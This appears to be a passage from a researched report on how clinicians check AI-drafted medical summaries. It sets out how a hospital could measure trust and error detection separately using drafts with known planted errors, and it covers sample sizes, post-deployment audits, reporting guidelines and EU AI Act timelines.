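But the physicians were sensibly selective. They relied on the summary alone 82.7% of the time for questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% of the time for questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. If a summary mentions no such reason, there may be none, or the AI may have left it out. The physicians seem to have recognised that they needed the record to tell the difference.

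References can't show clinicians what a summary leaves out. If the summary gives the wrong dose, a link can lead to the note with the right one, but a missing allergy has no sentence to attach a link to. Omissions were the more common kind of major error in the GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, so a tool with perfect references could still leave most of the serious errors hard to find. References might even make a summary look already checked.

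The physicians liked the summaries much more than the measured benefits would suggest. All eight said they were likely or very likely to use them in practice, and seven expected to save time, although the pilot found no clear time saving. But Verma and colleagues report that even minor apparent inaccuracies led some physicians to disregard the summaries entirely.

### Time costs and routine care

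The remedies differ in how much time they take and when.

| Remedy | Time cost | What routine use could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI course | 20 hours per clinician in the Pakistani trial | Clinicians may forget what they learned or go back to old habits |
| Accuracy score and traffic light | A glance per case, plus any checks that a warning prompts | Clinicians may start to ignore warnings after false alarms |
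| Explanations | A glance for a heat map, longer for a written explanation | Busy clinicians may skip them |
| Answering before the AI | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per case in the US trial | Clinicians may enter a careless first answer |
| References to source notes | No clear extra time in the pilot, but each check takes time | Clinicians may not open the notes |

The 20 hours are a lot of time to spend on an unproven benefit. In the earlier example of discharge letters, selective checking took 2 minutes per letter, so a doctor could selectively check 600 letters in the same time. A course might still be the better choice if it changed how a doctor checked thousands of letters over several years, but the trial tested physicians only once.

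In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI answered first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At these rates, a doctor making 20 such decisions a day would spend roughly 20 to 30 extra minutes on them. That might be reasonable for difficult diagnoses but not for routine ones such as sore throats.

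None of these experiments followed clinicians as they treated patients. Most used vignettes or images. Verma and colleagues used real records, but the physicians were answering a questionnaire. The participants also had time to think. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, without waiting patients or phone calls.

Wrong advice was also far more common than it should be in a clinic. In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong in the groups that received the errors. A physician who meets an error in every second case has good reason to stay alert and to watch a warning light that often turns red. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, even a fairly accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 recommendations, it would flag 9 of the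 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones, so only one warning in 12 would be genuine.

The use of older models matters less for some of these findings than for others. Researchers planted the errors, so the harm those errors did depends more on the physicians than on whether the advice came from GPT-4o or a newer model. But the advantage of seeing GPT-4's answers first depended on how accurate those answers were. A hospital would need to test a remedy with the tool it uses, at close to that tool's real error rate.

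## How should an evaluation measure trust and error detection separately?

An evaluation can distinguish trust from error detection by giving clinicians drafts whose errors the researchers already know, recording which errors the clinicians correct, and asking about trust in a separate question. Choudhury and colleagues did something similar with vignettes, recording each choice before asking about trust. A hospital could do this before introducing an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries.

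Suppose a hospital recruits 27 clinicians. Each clinician reviews, edits and signs 20 drafts. Five of the drafts each contain a single serious error, meaning one that could change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

### Building the set of drafts

The researchers first run the version of the tool the hospital plans to buy on the records of several hundred past patients. Two clinicians independently check each draft against the patient's record and list its errors, and a third settles disagreements. Their review shows how often the tool makes serious errors and provides real examples for the test.

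The reviewers need the whole record, including test results. The Groningen tool that Mehri and colleagues evaluated received laboratory and imaging results only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. A reviewer who read only the notes might not notice that a summary left out a dangerous potassium level.

Reviewers miss errors too, but the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists, for a total of 46. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If her 30 errors are also 60% of all the errors, there are about 50, and neither reviewer found about four of them. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everybody to see.

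Natural errors are realistic, but there may be too few serious ones, so the researchers also plant some. They can model these on the tool's own mistakes. If the tool left a blood thinner out of one patient's draft, they can delete a blood thinner from another's.

Before the test, the researchers sort every error by severity and type, such as a wrong detail, a hallucination or an omission, so that they can't decide afterwards that an error everybody missed was unimportant. Omissions need a separate count because a clinician can check every statement in a draft and still miss everything it leaves out.

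Each faulty draft contains only one serious error. If a draft contained three, a clinician who found one might become suspicious and search for the others, and evaluators could not link her trust rating to any one error.

The other 15 drafts contain no known serious error. Without them, a clinician who flagged every draft would get a perfect detection score. These drafts also show how often clinicians change a correct statement into a wrong one and how much time they spend checking text that needed no correction.

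### Clinicians and workload

The participants should be the people who will sign the drafts, who in many hospitals are mostly junior doctors. The researchers invite them at random from the staff rota, since volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, and give them the same training future users will get.

The clinicians in the test will not know the patients, whereas a doctor who has looked after someone for a week might spot a wrong diagnosis from memory. The researchers can give participants a one-page handover for each patient, but the test will still be more like a weekend shift, when doctors often discharge patients they have just met, than an ordinary weekday.

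Each clinician works through ten drafts in a quiet session and ten in a busy one. The researchers base both sessions on the hospital's own logs and staff rota. The quiet session might allow 50 minutes, and the busy one 30 minutes with several phone calls. They randomise the order of the sessions and which drafts appear in each, so that some clinicians read each draft in a quiet session and others read it in a busy one.

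### What to record

The main result for each error is whether it remains in the signed summary. Researchers should not use the total amount of editing instead. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of AI-drafted replies commonly measure edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Correcting 50 mg to 25 mg changes only two characters, while deleting a harmless paragraph may change 400.

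Clinicians also need a way to flag a statement they doubt but cannot verify. A doctor who writes "confirm dose with pharmacy" has detected a possible error without correcting it. The researchers count such a flag as a catch only if it identifies the specific error, because a general note such as "please check this letter" could apply to any draft.

The software logs which parts of the record each clinician opens and how long she spends on each draft, which helps explain missed errors. If she missed a wrong dose and never opened the medication list, a link to the list beside the dose might help. If she opened the list and still missed the error, showing the draft's dose next to the listed one might work better.

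### When to ask about trust

After signing each summary, the clinician answers the question "Apart from anything you changed, how far do you trust what the AI wrote?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Without the opening phrase, a clinician who had just corrected a serious error would probably give a low rating because of it, and the rating would mostly duplicate the detection result.

Questioning clinicians after every draft may make them more careful with the next one. A larger study could skip the question for a randomly chosen group and compare how many errors the two groups catch.

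The clinician also rates her trust in the tool as a whole before the first draft, after the last one and after the researchers reveal the errors. Between the second rating and the reveal, they ask how many serious errors she thinks she missed. If she missed three and answers "three", she knows that her checking is unreliable, but if she answers "none", she has no reason to check more carefully.

The researchers then show the clinician the errors she missed and tell her which ones they planted. Missing three planted errors should lower her confidence in her own checking, but not necessarily in the tool, because the tool didn't make those errors. The researchers therefore ask how confident she is in each. They also tell her how often the tool made serious errors of its own, because her trust in it should depend on that rate.

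### Detection against trust

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the 27 clinicians each have five chances to catch a serious error, for a total of 135. The main results table compares whether they caught the error with how much they trusted the draft, counting ratings of 5 or more as high trust.

| | High trust in the draft | Low trust in the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the error | 45 | 25 | 70 |
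| Missed the error | 48 | 17 | 65 |
| Total | 93 | 42 | 135 |

In 45 cases, the clinician corrected the error and trusted the rest of the draft. These cases support deployment, provided checking a draft takes less time than writing the summary from scratch. The hospital has no reason to lower these clinicians' trust.

In another 25 cases, the clinician caught the error but doubted the rest of the tool's output. The patient is safe from that error, but her doubt may lead her to recheck or rewrite everything. If such cases are common, the hospital should check the time logs to see whether the tool saves time before paying for it.

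The 48 errors that clinicians missed while trusting the draft are the strongest reason to delay deployment. These clinicians had no doubts that would have led them to check further, so the hospital needs either a more accurate tool or a review process that exposes errors even to people who don't suspect any. It should then repeat the test.

That leaves 17 cases in which the clinician had doubts but signed the summary with the error still in it. If most of these cases come from the busy session, she probably needed more time. If she searched the record and couldn't find the answer, better links or a pharmacist to call might help. The hospital could limit the tool to quieter wards until it has fixed the problem.

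Separate averages for trust and detection would hide these differences. Another hospital might also have 70 caught errors and 93 high trust ratings, but only 31 errors missed under high trust and 34 under low trust. Its clinicians more often sign a summary they doubt, so giving them time to check would probably help more there.

Suppose clinicians gave high trust ratings to 320 of the 405 error-free drafts (79%). That is close to the rate for drafts with a missed error, 48 of 65 (74%), so the hospital couldn't rely on low ratings to pick out drafts for a second check.

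### From detection to a decision

The risk to patients depends on both how often the tool makes serious errors and how often clinicians catch them, so a detection rate of 52% (70 of 135) is not enough to decide whether to deploy it. If the researchers found serious errors in 4 of every 100 natural drafts, and clinicians catch 52% of them, about 1.9 serious errors remain per 100 signed summaries. The researchers need to use the natural error rate in this calculation, not the 25% rate they created for the test.

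The evaluation should compare the errors that remain after clinicians review the tool's summaries with the errors in the summaries physicians write now. If reviewers find 3 serious errors per 100 physician-written summaries, the tool could make summaries safer even though clinicians miss half of its mistakes. If they find only 1, the tool would nearly double the number of serious errors. Before the test, the hospital should decide how many remaining errors it will accept and set a stricter limit for those that could kill a patient. A single average of trust, writing quality and accuracy can't replace this comparison, because a high score for writing can offset a dangerous mistake.

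### How many clinicians?

The hospital wants to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points. For a rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

> Chances to catch an error = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96

This assumes that the chances are independent, but five chances for the same clinician are not. A careful doctor may catch all five, and a hurried one may catch none. If the correlation between one clinician's results is 0.1, five errors per clinician require a larger sample:

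> Multiplier = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

Multiplying 96 by 1.4 gives about 135 chances, or 27 clinicians. The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody knows before the test.

| Errors per clinician | Correlation | Chances needed | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not matter | 96 | 96 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 135 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 211 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 182 | 19 |

Showing each clinician ten errors instead of five reduces the number of clinicians needed by only eight. It also either makes errors more common in the test or doubles the amount each clinician has to read, so five is a reasonable compromise.

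The researchers also need many different errors. If all 27 clinicians saw the same five, the result would describe only those five, however precise it looked. With 45 errors, each error can go to three clinicians. But some errors are hard for everybody, so the three results for one error will be similar. A correlation of 0.2 between them would raise the multiplier to about 1.8 and the sample to about 173 chances, or 35 clinicians, so 27 is close to the minimum.

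A sample of this size is large enough only for the main question. If the 135 chances to detect an error were divided equally among three types of error, the detection rate for each type would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The difference between quiet and busy sessions would be uncertain by about 16 points, so the hospital could not rule out chance if detection fell from 57% in the quiet session to 47% in the busy one. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many clinicians.

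### Could planted errors mislead the hospital?

The test includes a serious error in one of every four drafts, while the tool by itself makes one in 25. AHRQ describes how people monitor a highly reliable system less closely over time and miss its rare errors. Clinicians in the test will see errors often enough to stay alert, so they may catch a larger share of them than they would on the ward.

At the natural rate of 1 error in 25 drafts, each clinician would have to review 125 drafts to encounter five errors, which would take more than eight hours at four minutes per draft. A faster option is to give a random group of clinicians a long run of error-free drafts before the first error. If they catch far fewer errors than the others, the hospital's main estimate is too optimistic.

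Planted errors may also be too obvious. Researchers can check this by mixing 20 planted errors with 20 natural ones and asking experts who haven't seen them before to identify which are planted. Experts who can't tell the difference should get about half right. If clinicians in the main test catch 70% of the planted errors and 40% of the natural ones, the planted ones were probably too easy. Even the 40% may overstate how often clinicians catch natural errors, since the test includes only those that reviewers managed to find.

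Clinicians will know that researchers are watching, which tends to make people more careful. Researchers can reduce this effect by running the test on ordinary ward computers and not saying how many drafts contain errors. They should still tell participants that some drafts may be wrong, because future users will know this too. Afterwards, they should explain the planted errors. An ethics committee has to approve what the researchers withhold.

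Clinicians might also be less careful in a test because no patient will suffer if they miss something, so the measured detection rate is not a strict upper limit on the rate in practice. But alertness and observation both raise the measured rate, so a poor result should worry the hospital more than a good result should reassure it.

Planted errors must never reach a real patient. The researchers should use closed cases with the identifying details removed, in a copy of the record system that can't send letters, update medication lists or write to the live record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI that helps manage patients' messages, recommends a secure, isolated environment for the same reason. The researchers should delete the altered drafts when the test ends.

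### Checking signed summaries after deployment

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can measure detection without planting errors. It saves each AI draft and the version the clinician signed, and auditors check a random sample of these pairs against the patients' records. If an error appears only in the draft, the clinician removed it, although she may have done so without noticing it while shortening the text. She either missed or left any error that appears in both versions.

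Suppose auditors check 400 signed summaries and their drafts. They find one serious error in each of 16 drafts, and clinicians removed nine of the errors before signing. The seven left in the signed summaries are a rate of 1.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 3.6%. The detection rate is 9 out of 16, or 56%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval is 30% to 80%.

Auditors would need roughly 96 natural errors to estimate detection as precisely as the test did. Finding that many would mean checking about 2,400 summaries, which would take 800 hours at 20 minutes each. The hospital therefore needs the test to estimate detection before deployment, but the audit is better for showing how many serious errors patients' records contain.

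The sample has to be random, because a review of complaints would include only the errors that somebody noticed. Auditors can include extra patients who take many drugs, since mistakes may be more common in their cases, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the overall error rate. They should also look for errors that clinicians introduced while editing.

The hospital should repeat the audit when the model changes. In Groningen, the supplier of the record system chose and maintained the model, and the research team could not replace it. A hospital in that position needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

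Logs of how often clinicians open the record before signing can give earlier warning, since the hospital can read them every week. If that rate fell from 60% of summaries to 30%, an extra audit would be justified, though checking less can be sensible if the tool has become more accurate.

### What published guidance asks for

The most relevant reporting guideline is DECIDE-AI, a checklist for early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in real care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). Researchers who follow it report how they defined and identified significant errors, how often these occurred, what caused them and how they might affect patients. They also report how often users agreed with the AI and why users departed from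 its advice.

The checklist has no item on trust. The experts discussed one but left it out because researchers have no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. Vasey and colleagues call for more research on this and say that users' level of trust in a system, appropriate or not, will influence its effect on decisions.

DECIDE-AI also has no item for the share of known errors that clinicians detect. Agreement with the AI is a poor substitute, since clinicians can agree with a wrong draft. DECIDE-AI requires researchers to list significant user errors, which could include failures to notice the AI's mistakes, but researchers can list only the errors they looked for.

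Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist does not show that a study used good methods. Mehri and colleagues, for example, reported the Groningen study under DECIDE-AI, but they disabled editing to assess the AI's unaided output. In daily use, the hospital requires clinicians to review and edit the drafts, but the study could not show whether they would find the errors.

DECIDE-AI covers only "live" studies, in which decisions affect real patients, so it suits the first weeks of use better than it suits a test with planted errors. For a later randomised trial, researchers would use CONSORT-AI, which includes an analysis of error cases, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

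A newer framework comes closer to separating trust from detection. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose different measures for concepts that studies often mix:

| Concept | Measure that Karraz and Shahin propose | Equivalent in the discharge-summary test |
|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration | Correlation between clinicians' confidence and the AI's reliability | Trust in faulty and error-free drafts |
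| Automation bias | How often clinicians accept advice known to be wrong | Share of known errors left in signed summaries |
| Mental workload | A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX | Quiet and busy sessions |
| Depth of checking | Time spent on independent reasoning, or how often clinicians document it | Logs of source checks and time |

The correlation between a clinician's confidence and a tool's reliability can be high even when she is overconfident. Suppose a tool is right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on three tasks, and her confidence in it is 90%, 95% and 100%. The correlation is perfect, but she is overconfident on every task. Researchers should therefore report the gap between confidence and reliability as well as the correlation.

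Accepting wrong advice doesn't always reflect automation bias, because a clinician might have made the same error without the tool. The discharge-summary test can't measure how many errors clinicians would have made unaided, so the hospital also needs to audit summaries that physicians wrote themselves.

Karraz and Shahin add the concept of AI omission trust, which means treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They suggest comparing how often clinicians check for themselves when the AI reports nothing with how often they check without AI. For a discharge summary, researchers could count how often clinicians open the allergy list when the draft mentions no allergies. An omitted allergy would be easy to overlook in an incident report because the draft contains no wrong statement to cite.

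One proposal for language models is to use regular audits for hallucinations and "verification challenges embedded in workflow". Such challenges could keep clinicians alert, but they are safer to run as separate exercises with past cases. If errors were planted in live drafts, a single software failure could leave a false dose in a real patient's record.

Karraz and Shahin based MDEF-AI on a review of 52 publications and have not tested it. They describe its claims as propositions for others to test. A hospital can therefore use the framework as a list of things to measure, but not as evidence that measuring them makes patients safer.

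### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing each system to understand its limits, stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on it (named in the Act as "automation bias"), and disregard or override its output.

The article does not set a detection rate or require a test with known errors. A maker might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual and adding a button for rejecting the output. But clinicians who know about automation bias can still miss errors, as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests. A test with known errors would provide much better evidence of whether a clinician's review works.

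These duties do not yet apply to medical AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The data chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* gives the new dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Rules apply from |
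|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need approval from an outside body, if they are AI systems or use AI as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |

Many tools that draft discharge summaries may fall outside both groups. Mehri and colleagues state that the Groningen tool is not a medical device under current European rules because it supports documentation rather than decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which, according to Mondaq, excludes systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience.

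The status of ambient scribes is less clear. According to ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie*, a Dutch article from May 2026, they could count as low-risk administrative AI, but many healthcare providers prefer to postpone using them because of the legal uncertainty. A scribe that also suggested a diagnosis would be harder to classify as purely administrative.

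The amendments limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. The medical technology chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would put some software in a lower risk class. Software that no longer needed outside approval would then fall outside the high-risk rules for medical devices.

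A drafting tool's legal classification is a poor guide to whether it needs testing. An administrative tool that leaves a blood thinner out of a discharge summary can harm a patient as badly as a diagnostic tool that gives wrong advice. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians would notice such an error may have to pay for the test itself or make testing a condition of purchase.
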